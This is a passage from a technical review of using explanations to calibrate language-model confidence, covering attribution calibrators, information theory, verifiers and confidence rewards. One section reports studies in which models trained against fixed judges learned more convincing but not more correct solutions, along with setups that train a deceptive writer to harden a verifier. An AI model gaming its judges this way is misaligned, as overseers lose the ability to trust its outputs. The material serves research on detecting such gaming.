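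When words interact, no linear formula fits every version, so the scores depend on which versions get the most weight. LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original. SHAP gives more weight to versions with nearly all or nearly none of the words left, because its scores then equal Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players. A passage with only three words left is barely readable, which may be why SHAP did slightly worse in these experiments.

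### From word scores to a calibrator

Every question has different words, so a calibrator cannot use the raw scores directly. Ye and Durrett grouped the words by their place (question, passage or answer) and by 25 grammatical tags, and added up the scores in each group. One input, for example, is the total score of the proper nouns in the question. There are 78 sums, three for the places alone and 75 for the combinations of place and tag.

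The calibrator is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. It learned from 500 labelled examples of the new dataset, and the results are averages over 20 random splits of the data. The comparison has three levels:

- The baseline has the seven inputs that Kamath and colleagues used, two lengths and five probabilities.
- BOWPROP, the control, adds 78 inputs that describe which types of word occur where, for 85 in total.
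- LIMECAL and SHAPCAL add the 78 sums of attribution scores, for 163 in total.

### The gain over the control

The main model was a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Its average F1 there was 92.2. (F1 gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the right one.) Ye and Durrett then tested it on three other datasets. SQUAD-ADV adds a distractor to the end of each SQuAD passage, a sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. TRIVIAQA has trivia questions with text from the web, and many HOTPOTQA questions need several steps of reasoning. The table gives the coverage-F1 area, which is the coverage-accuracy area with F1 in place of accuracy:

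| Order of the answers | SQUAD-ADV | TRIVIAQA | HOTPOTQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (equals average F1) | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Model's own probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven-input calibrator | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| BOWPROP | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| SHAPCAL | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| LIMECAL | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

LIMECAL's average gain over BOWPROP was 6.4 points on SQUAD-ADV, 1.1 on TRIVIAQA and 1.6 on HOTPOTQA. The gains varied little between splits, with standard deviations of 1.4, 0.2 and 0.4. On SQUAD-ADV, the quarter of answers to which LIMECAL gave the highest confidence averaged an F1 of 92.3, about the model's usual level on SQuAD. The same quarter for BOWPROP averaged 82.9.

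On SQUAD-ADV, ranking answers by the model's own probability was hardly better than ranking them at random, because the model was often confident in the distractor's answer. On the other two datasets, the probability already ranked the answers fairly well, so explanations could improve the ranking less.

The control made the biggest difference to the interpretation of two further tests. Ye and Durrett took a model trained on the same kind of task as E-SNLI and applied it to QNLI, where it must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and to MRPC, where it must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. These are the accuracies in per cent:

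| | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| BOWPROP | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| LIMECAL | 75.0 | 73.6 |

LIMECAL beat the uncalibrated model by 24.5 points on QNLI, but only 1.0 of these points came from the attribution scores. With two possible labels, a calibrator that detects a wrong answer can also identify the right one, so it can learn to solve the task itself. BOWPROP's inputs were useful for this because, on QNLI and MRPC, they also recorded which words the two texts shared. On MRPC, the attribution scores added 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 between splits, so they probably added nothing in some splits.

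With only 100 labelled examples, LIMECAL still had the largest area on all five datasets. Its lead over BOWPROP was 3.7 points on SQUAD-ADV, 1.1 on TRIVIAQA, 1.6 on HOTPOTQA, 0.1 on QNLI and 6.7 on MRPC. The MRPC lead is partly due to BOWPROP being a weak control. BOWPROP had too many inputs for so few examples, and on MRPC it did worse than a calibrator that used only the label probabilities. LIMECAL beat that calibrator by 2.4 points. On TRIVIAQA and HOTPOTQA, BOWPROP did worse than the model's own probability, which LIMECAL beat by less than a point.

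BOWPROP does not control for how easily the answer's probability drops when words are removed. LIME also reveals this, because it runs the model on thousands of altered inputs to compute the attribution scores. Comparing against a calibrator given only the average size of the drop would show whether it matters which words caused the drop, but Ye and Durrett do not make that comparison.

### Why planted distractors gave the largest gain

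On SQUAD-ADV, the calibrator's most important input was the total attribution score of the proper nouns in the question. In the Hamburg example, a distractor might be "The Mill River flows through Norwalk." A model whose answer depends on "Hamburg" is less likely to take its answer from this sentence than one that matches only "river flows through." Ye and Durrett give the same explanation, that distractors typically contain the wrong names.

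A rule this specific may not work on other data. Ye and Durrett therefore trained calibrators on one dataset and tested them on another. The table shows how far LIMECAL's area was above or below that of the model's own probability:

| Trained on | Tested on SQUAD-ADV | Tested on TRIVIAQA | Tested on HOTPOTQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD-ADV | | −3.8 | −4.3 |
| TRIVIAQA | −1.6 | | +1.3 |
| HOTPOTQA | −2.1 | +1.2 | |

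The calibrator that used attribution scores transferred between TRIVIAQA and HOTPOTQA, but not to or from SQUAD-ADV. Even in the two directions where it transferred, the seven-input calibrator scored within 0.3 and 0.9 points of it.

Transfer to SQUAD-ADV did work in a test that also included ordinary SQuAD questions. Kamath and colleagues had designed this kind of test to imitate users whose questions only sometimes resemble the model's training data. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset not used to train the calibrator. With a calibrator trained on SQuAD alone, the model could answer 53.7% of the questions at 80% accuracy. This rose to 56.1% when half of the calibrator's training examples came from a third dataset. With no calibrator, and those outside examples added to the model's own training data instead, the figure was 51.8%. A perfect ranking would have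 allowed 74.9%, so most of the possible improvement remained.

In Ye and Durrett's version, a LIMECAL trained on SQuAD and TRIVIAQA reached an area of 90.9 on a mixture of SQuAD and SQUAD-ADV, compared with 85.3 for BOWPROP. With HOTPOTQA in place of TRIVIAQA, the areas were 91.7 and 85.1. So the calibrator was useful against distractors without training on labelled ones. It may have learned what the scores look like when the model answers a SQuAD question correctly. But it may also have learned to tell ordinary SQuAD passages from altered ones, which would improve the ranking even if it could not find the errors among the altered ones.

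### Measured scores and generated sentences

Attribution scores measure how the model behaves when its input changes, but they added only 1.1 points on TRIVIAQA and 1.6 on HOTPOTQA. Written explanations added 4.4 points of coverage-accuracy area on ADVHOTPOT, although nothing guarantees that they are connected to the process that produced the answer. The models, questions and measures differ, so these results do not show that written explanations are better. They do show that an explanation can help a calibrator without a proven connection to the model's behaviour, and that one with such a connection may help only a little.

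ADVHOTPOT and SQUAD-ADV both contain planted decoys. On both datasets, many errors had one known cause, and the calibrator had an input that could detect it. That input captured words combined from two paragraphs on ADVHOTPOT and neglected names on SQUAD-ADV. Having an input that matched the cause seems to have mattered more than whether the explanation was a set of attribution scores or written text.

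Attribution scores can also be misleading. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which exact Shapley values assign importance to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that one variant of SHAP can credit an input the classifier never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. Variants that replace inputs independently instead query the model on unnatural inputs, such as masked text. A calibrator can still learn from flawed scores if the flaws are consistent, so its success is not evidence that the scores describe the model correctly.

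### The cost, and the alternative of fine-tuning

For each question, Ye and Durrett ran the main model on 2,048 altered versions, or about 512 for the shorter inputs of QNLI and MRPC. At 2,048 runs per question, training a calibrator on 500 questions takes about a million runs, and each new question takes another 2,048. They suggest the method for users who pay for access to a model but not for each query. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation. It learns once how a model's attention weights predict the effect of removing text, then reuses the result on new inputs, but it requires access to the model's internals.

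Someone with access to a model's internals can also fine-tune it. Fine-tuning the question-answering model on the same 500 examples gave areas of 92.7 on SQUAD-ADV, 77.6 on TRIVIAQA and 82.5 on HOTPOTQA. LIMECAL was ahead only on TRIVIAQA, by 1.1 points. Fine-tuning also improved the answers, raising average F1 on SQUAD-ADV from 68.0 to 84.3, while LIMECAL left them unchanged. On QNLI and MRPC, fine-tuning was over 5 points more accurate than LIMECAL.

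### Earlier and later tests

Rajani and Mooney (2018), in *Stacking With Auxiliary Features for Visual Question Answering*, had already used explanations to judge answers. They combined three systems that answer questions about images, using a classifier that predicted whether each proposed answer was right. For each system, they made a heat map of the image regions that influenced its answer, and they gave the classifier the similarity of each pair of maps. Adding these similarities after all the other inputs raised accuracy from 65.5% to 67.3%. But when they removed one group of inputs at a time from the full system, accuracy fell least without the similarities and most without the question and answer types.

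Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, repeated the SHAP experiment with another RoBERTa trained on SQuAD. They also tried four cheaper methods, which compute attribution scores from the model's attention weights or gradients. These are their AUC scores for the basic model, in per cent:

| Dataset | Probability only | With SHAP | With the four cheaper methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD-ADV | 68.5 | 84.3 | 77.8 to 78.1 |
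| TRIVIAQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 70.9 to 72.2 |
| HOTPOTQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 73.9 to 74.6 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 77.5 to 77.9 |
| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 to 76.2 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 76.8 to 78.1 |

SHAP improved on the probability everywhere, but Sachdeva and colleagues had no control like BOWPROP, so the gains may come partly from facts about the input. For example, a sum of scores over the nouns also reflects how many nouns there are. Outside SQUAD-ADV, all five methods gave nearly the same results, as we would expect if much of the gain came from such facts. On SQUAD-ADV, the methods that need less compute reached about 78, close to BOWPROP's 77.4 in the original study, though scores from the two studies are only roughly comparable. Only SHAP, which masks words and measures how the output changes, did clearly better.

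Calibrators without explanations do not always improve on the model's own probability. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared several methods on 17 datasets, and none consistently and considerably beat the model's probability. Its calibrators learned only from data like the main model's training data, whereas LIMECAL's best results relied on 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, which a user may not have.

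*Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal, Ye and Durrett, 2022) used attribution scores to predict which of two models would do better on new data. On three artificial datasets, the researchers knew which misleading cue the models might follow. LIME scores on ten examples picked the better model 93% to 95% of the time, and plain accuracy on the same examples did so 90% to 95% of the time. On more realistic data, accuracy was "a surprisingly strong baseline", especially when the designer did not know in advance how the data would differ.

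Attribution scores can also guide the training of the main model. Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, penalized a model when the words in an example it got wrong had larger scores than the words in one it got right. After temperature scaling, the penalty lowered the calibration error of BERT, an older language model, from 1.14% to 0.64% on one dataset. They did not compare their method with Ye and Durrett's because of the computation required, and they did not measure whether the method ranked answers better.

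*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that detects answers that contradict the documents a model has retrieved. The system divides the probability of each generated word among seven sources, including the documents, the user's question and the layers that store much of the model's knowledge. It averages these shares by word type and passes the 126 averages to a classifier made of decision trees. The AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral-7B and 0.82 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for the best rival tested. For Llama3-8B, the system roughly matched the best rival on the same dataset and was ahead on two of three measures on another.

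Averaging the scores by word type worked better than averaging them over all words, but it may also reveal which types of word an answer contains, which is the information BOWPROP was designed to control for. The signals also differed between models. A large contribution from the final normalization layer to the numbers in an answer pointed to an error in Llama2-7B but to a correct answer in Llama2-13B. A calibrator trained on one model's attribution scores may therefore be misleading for another model, even one in the same family.

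## What an explanation can add in theory

Explanations helped some of these calibrators a lot and others hardly at all. A simple argument suggests that they should never help. Suppose every question has exactly one right answer. The question and the model's answer then settle between them whether the answer is right, so a judge who knew everything would learn nothing from the explanation. In the notation of information theory,

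I(C; E | X, Y) = 0

Here X is the question with any accompanying passage, Y is the model's answer, E is the explanation, and C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given". The expression is therefore how much E reduces uncertainty about C for someone who already knows X and Y. It equals H(C | X, Y) − H(C | X, Y, E), where H is uncertainty in bits (1 for a fair coin toss, 0 for a known fact). Both terms are zero because X and Y determine C.

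A similar result holds for some questions that the input does not settle. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) considers a model that must infer a pupil's misconception in algebra from an answer that several misconceptions could have produced. If the model writes its chain of thought using only the problem, the pupil's answer and random noise, the chain adds no information about which misconception the pupil has. Only new evidence, such as the pupil's working, can add that information.

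Before the model answers, even the all-knowing judge is uncertain, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Finlay and colleagues distinguish the chance of success given only the question from the chance given the question, the reasoning and the answer. If a model solves a question in seven attempts out of ten, the judge's estimate is 0.7 before the model answers and 0 or 1 once the judge sees the answer, whether or not it also sees the reasoning.

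Any real gain therefore comes from the calibrator's limits. The calibrator may not have access to the question. Ye and Durrett's ADVHOTPOT calibrator received only a probability and an overlap score, so the score could have provided information about the question that was otherwise unavailable to the calibrator. Controls such as BOWPROP test for this. A calibrator may also have the question but be unable to solve it, a limit that Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for.

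### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the coded text tells as much about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. A reader without that computation learns almost nothing from the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Applied to explanations, the definition is

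I_V(E → C | X, Y) = H_V(C | X, Y) − H_V(C | X, Y, E)

Each H_V is the average −log₂ of the probability that the best predictor in V gives to the true outcome. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's measure. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decoding a message does. An explanation may do the same if the model has already done part of the computation and the reader only has to follow it.

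The usable information in an explanation cannot be negative in theory, because the reader can ignore the explanation, but estimates of it can be. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) estimated it at −0.222 for film reviews, within 0.005 of zero for five other datasets, and 0.178 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The negative estimate means the trained reader did worse than the best one in its family, as BOWPROP did with 100 examples. The one clearly positive estimate is for arithmetic, where an explanation sets out intermediate results that a reader can use.

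In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) used the idea to score written explanations. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer "refrigerator", they first wrote an empty explanation, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then trained one model to predict the answer from the empty explanation and another to predict it from both the empty explanation and the real one. The score is the log-probability that the second model gives the answer minus the log-probability that the first gives it. It is positive if the real explanation adds support for the answer, and negative if it points to a different answer.

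This score measures support for whatever answer the model gave, but a calibrator needs evidence about whether that answer is right. When Chen and colleagues scored chains of thought on commonsense questions, LaMDA, a Google model, was less accurate than GPT-3 (59% against 77%) but had a higher average score (0.99 against 0.92). Within each model, the scores for right and wrong answers had similar distributions. An explanation that supports its answer well can therefore be useless to a calibrator.

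### One explanation, four readers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of how an explanation could help a weak reader. A small language model had to find how many pictures three people drew in total, given that Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A reader that cannot turn the story into sums can still catch the error by redoing the last addition.

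Suppose a model answers 100 problems like this and gets 60 right. Of the 40 wrong answers, 25 come with a slip in the addition. The other 15 start from a misreading of the story and add up correctly, as do all 60 right ones. Without the explanations, a reader that can only check sums gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. With them, it gives 0 to the 25 answers with a slip and 60/75, or 0.80, to the rest. Its uncertainty falls from 0.97 bits to 0.54, so the explanations hold 0.43 bits of usable information for this reader. The table compares it with three others by Brier score:

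| Reader | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot check sums or solve problems | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Checks sums but solves no problems | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Checks sums and solves a random half of the problems | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Solves every problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An explanation helps a reader most when the reader can check the steps but can't solve the problem itself. A reader that can already check the steps gains less as it learns to solve more of the problems. A calibrator much stronger than the model that wrote the explanations should therefore gain little from them, except on problems that are harder to solve than to check.

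### Whether checking is easier than solving

Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a logical formula that is true for exactly one assignment of true and false to its variables. A program can check a proposed assignment by going through the formula once, but under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient method can find the assignment for every such formula. An explanation that contains the assignment is therefore valuable to any reader with realistic limits on computation, however strong.

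Producing an answer can also be easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of right answers grows. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be hard to tell whether two given networks have the same structure.

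Evidence that language models check work better than they produce it is less clear than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models marked the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems. They consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right when solving. But a model that marked every step as correct would have the same score on both, so even slight skill at spotting errors could produce this gap. Facts may have no steps to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that they verified them better than they produced them only within a certain range of exposure during training. Similarly, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a small verifier can catch a wrong sign in a chemistry derivation without knowing the answer, but has more trouble when the larger model starts from a confident false belief.

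The writer's strength matters too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was smaller on the easiest and hardest problems. It also shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger, because verifiers rejected fewer of the stronger models' wrong solutions. In the example above, a stronger writer might only misread stories and never add incorrectly, so the reader who checks the sums would find no errors.

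### Whether the answer should come first

One hypothesis is that explanations reveal more errors when the model writes them after the answer. A model that has already given a wrong answer may have to invent support for it, and that support may contradict the passage. A model that explains first can make a mistake in the explanation and carry it into the answer without any visible conflict. An explanation written first may also add less, because the answer's probability already reflects it.

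The evidence is mixed. On SYNTH, the explanation's factuality matched the answer's correctness far more often when InstructGPT answered first, but reversing two sentences in the worked examples removed that advantage. On ADVHOTPOT, the explanation score improved the ranking by about 4 points in either order.

A test by Chen and colleagues counts against the idea that invented support is usually visible. They added random noise to the input of a model that answered before explaining. The model made more mistakes, but up to a fairly high level of noise its explanations scored as well as before, because it made up reasonable-sounding support for wrong answers. The test used commonsense questions, which came with no passage that could contradict the made-up support. If the hypothesis is right, it probably holds only where the reader has a text to check the explanation against.

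### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score has two parts, and explanations matter mainly for one of them. If s is the stated confidence, c the outcome (1 or 0) and a(s) the actual accuracy of all answers with confidence s, then

average of (s − c)² = average of (s − a(s))² + average of a(s)(1 − a(s))

*Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) credits this formula to a 1983 paper by DeGroot and Fienberg. The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second, the refinement loss, is large when right and wrong answers share the same confidence. The next table applies the formula to the 100 arithmetic answers:

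| Confidence | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 without a slip, 0.3 with one | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 without a slip, 0 with one | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A reader can remove the whole calibration loss without any explanations by lowering every confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. The refinement loss falls only when the reader uses the explanations to separate the 25 answers that contain a slip from the others, so it is the fairer test of whether the explanations helped.

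*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) further splits the refinement loss into loss from information the score discards and loss from uncertainty that the available inputs can't resolve. In the paper's example, half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance. A constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from treating the two groups alike and 0.09 from chance. An all-knowing judge would have no uncertainty about a question with one right answer, so the entire refinement loss on such a question comes from missing information that was available in principle.

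They also prove that when the loss uses log-probabilities instead of squared errors, its second part falls by exactly the conditional mutual information of whatever the predictor learns. For the reader that could only check sums, this reduction is the 0.43 bits.

### The ceiling on choosing among candidates

A calibrator can correct a wrong answer only if it has a right one to switch to. If it chooses among k candidates, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions for which at least one candidate is right. If each candidate is an independent attempt that succeeds with probability p, that share is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

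This formula is too optimistic when some questions are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. They actually include one for only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. But on E-SNLI, the three labels always include the right one, so perfect accuracy was possible and only the calibrator's errors limited it.

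Those errors set a second, lower ceiling. Suppose a calibrator accepts right candidates with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the system picks at random among the accepted ones. As the number of candidates grows, Iyengar shows, the chance of picking a right one rises only to

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the limit is 66%. With ten candidates, at least one would be right 97% of the time, but the system's accuracy would already be within half a percentage point of the limit. Halving f to 0.1 would raise the limit to 79%, which adding more candidates could not do. On MATH, the accuracy of choosing Llama's most common answer levelled off near 43%, although enough attempts produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems.

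Extra readers are of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to another set of mathematics problems were each judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

### Explanations rewarded for convincing the reader

The arguments so far depend on the model writing as it did when the calibrator learned from it. If training rewards the model for explanations that score well, it can learn to remove the signs of error without removing the errors. If the arithmetic model learned to hide all 25 slips, the sum-checking reader would give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.80, but only 60 would be right. Its Brier score would be 0.28, worse than the 0.24 it would get by ignoring the explanations. Retraining the reader would only bring it back to 0.24, because the explanations would no longer help it tell right answers from wrong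 ones.

Wang tested this with two small Qwen models, trained on GSM8K to write solutions that a fixed judge would accept. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5 points, so the same training could have improved its accuracy. The smaller model showed no clear gain under either reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

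Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings). Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions. It accepted the "31 pictures" answer with a score of 0.82, although the error was in a single addition.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own judgments and saw acceptance rise from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou also points out that acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, which was 80 points here. The actual gap was 74. The risk is therefore greatest for models that are often wrong, which also most need a calibrator.

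One proposed remedy is to train the reader against a deliberately deceptive writer. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model is trained to write up a solver's answer faithfully, and another, which knows the right answer, is trained to argue for a wrong one. The reader, called the verifier, learns to tell their write-ups apart. The paper proves that at equilibrium the first model reports the solver's answer faithfully and the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, though practical training may not reach that equilibrium.

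### Learning to verify reasoning

Theorists have also asked how many examples a reader needs to learn to check reasoning. Balcan and colleagues study a verifier that reads a problem and a list of steps and decides whether each step follows from the ones before. They assume that a perfect verifier exists among a known set of |H| candidates, and that each training trace comes with a label for its first faulty step. To be wrong on at most a share ε of new traces, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

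(1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. With a million candidates and ε and δ both 0.05, that is about 340.

This guarantee covers only traces like those in training. If the verifier rejects a step and the model tries again, the new trace comes from a different distribution, and after enough attempts a faulty one may pass. Balcan and colleagues therefore also study verifiers that must reject every faulty trace on most problems. If each problem has few correct traces and the learner sees them all, the number of training problems needed still grows with ln|H|, provided the set of possible steps is finite. If there are many correct traces and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, the number needed can grow with |H| itself, which in this example would raise it from hundreds to millions.

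*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner allowed to accept a few faulty steps can avoid many of the mistakes made by a learner allowed to accept none. The paper counts mistakes on an arbitrary sequence of traces, and counts accepting a faulty step separately from rejecting a good one. Suppose exactly one trace is faulty, and each of the |H| candidate verifiers names a different one. A learner that must never accept a faulty trace has to reject every trace that could be the faulty one, so it may wrongly reject |H| − 1 good traces. A learner allowed one such error can accept every trace until the faulty one turns up, and that single mistake identifies the correct verifier.

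They also show how a verifier can improve a weak model. Suppose the model has at least a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. It may complete a ten-step solution only once in about 1,000 attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model retries any step that fails, the model needs to write about 20 steps on average. This avoids the limit on choosing among complete answers, because the system builds a solution that the model would rarely have written alone. With a learned verifier, the system sometimes replies "I don't know", and the chance of a wrong solution depends on how often the verifier accepts faulty steps.

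The verifier has to learn from how the model reacts to the verifier's decisions. In one construction, wrongly rejecting a good step makes the model more likely to write a faulty step that it would otherwise almost never write. A perfect verifier never wrongly rejects a step, so training data recorded with one contain no such cases, and a verifier trained on those data can go on to accept the faulty step. A calibrator trained once on a fixed set of explanations has the same weakness if the model later sees the calibrator's scores and revises in response.

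These theorems assume more than the calibrators in the earlier experiments had. Ye and Durrett's formulas, which put a few weights on a word count, are not close to a perfect verifier. Their labels also marked only final answers, so they did not show the learner where the reasoning went wrong.

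## Calibrators that read the whole response

Ye and Durrett's calibrator reduced each explanation to a single number, the overlap score, and was trained on at most 128 labelled examples. Later calibrators are language models that read the question, the explanation and the answer as text and output a probability that the answer is right. They need thousands of labelled examples, but researchers don't have to choose beforehand which feature of an explanation indicates an error.

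### From choosing solutions to rating them

The first of these readers chose among solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had a language model write many solutions to each school arithmetic problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the best one. An outcome verifier like this learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give the usual training loss for a solution y to a problem x:

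−z log r(x, y) − (1 − z) log(1 − r(x, y))

Here r(x, y) is the verifier's output, between 0 and 1, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an output of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. The average loss is lowest when the output equals the true chance of being right, so an outcome verifier is also a calibrator.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained verifiers on labels for the individual steps of a solution. A step verifier estimates whether the solution is correct up to a given step, so it can show where the solution goes wrong, but someone has to label the steps. In APRICOT, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to assign a confidence to the main model's answer. The second model needs only the main model's input and output text, so the method works for models available only through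 a paid API.

A calibrator that can read the whole response may also be able to answer the question itself, which was not a problem with word overlap. If it is given the question "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", a page of reasoning and the answer "Marlowe", it can reject the answer without using the reasoning. It can also learn which kinds of question the main model usually gets wrong. A fair control is therefore a calibrator trained on only the question and the answer.

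### A classifier for one model and one task

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote many responses and received a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The researchers then trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to read the question, the reasoning and the answer and estimate whether the answer was right.

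They did this once with 20,000 HotpotQA questions and once with 15,000 mathematics problems. In the HotpotQA training set, a third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked both. The main test used 1,000 questions with both paragraphs present.

Training on correctness alone made the model state a confidence near 100% for almost every answer. It got 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions right, so its calibration error was 0.37. The classifier reduced the error to 0.07. The next table compares several sources of confidence. The linear probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, and the last two rows show results for a different training method, RLCR. The "New tasks" figures are averages over six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

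| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: AUROC | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: calibration error | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
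| Classifier trained on log loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Classifier trained on Brier score | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a warm-up | | | | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA could be achieved without reading the responses. A constant confidence of 0.63 would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.233. The classifier, which read every response, scored 0.22, about 0.01 better. Its advantage was larger in mathematics. On held-out problems from the training collection, where 68.8% of answers were right, its Brier score was 0.16, compared with 0.215 for the best constant.

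The probability of the answer's words also ranked the HotpotQA answers better than the classifier did, although the 95% intervals (about 0.04 either way) overlap. That probability was badly overconfident. Rescaling could correct much of this, but Damani and colleagues did not include a rescaled version. Their HotpotQA results therefore provide no evidence that a 7-billion-parameter classifier that reads the reasoning does better than this probability, which the main model produces anyway.

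On mathematics the classifier was far ahead, at 0.78 against 0.52. Damani and colleagues note that a model usually commits to its answer while reasoning. If its reasoning reaches 71, the model copies 71 into the answer with near certainty, whether or not 71 is right. But the subject of the questions cannot be the whole cause. The answer probabilities of the model trained on HotpotQA ranked its answers well on two mathematics datasets, with AUROCs of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, compared with 0.54 and 0.48 for the model trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics may have taught the model to finish its calculation before it starts the answer, in which case the answer's probability would not indicate whether the answer is right.

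None of these classifiers was compared with a control that read only the question or only the question and answer. This omission matters most on test questions with missing paragraphs, where the log-loss classifier's AUROC rose to 0.77. A classifier that checked whether the passages contained the necessary facts could predict many of those errors without seeing the response.

### Training the model to state its confidence

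Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), does without a second model. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability honestly.

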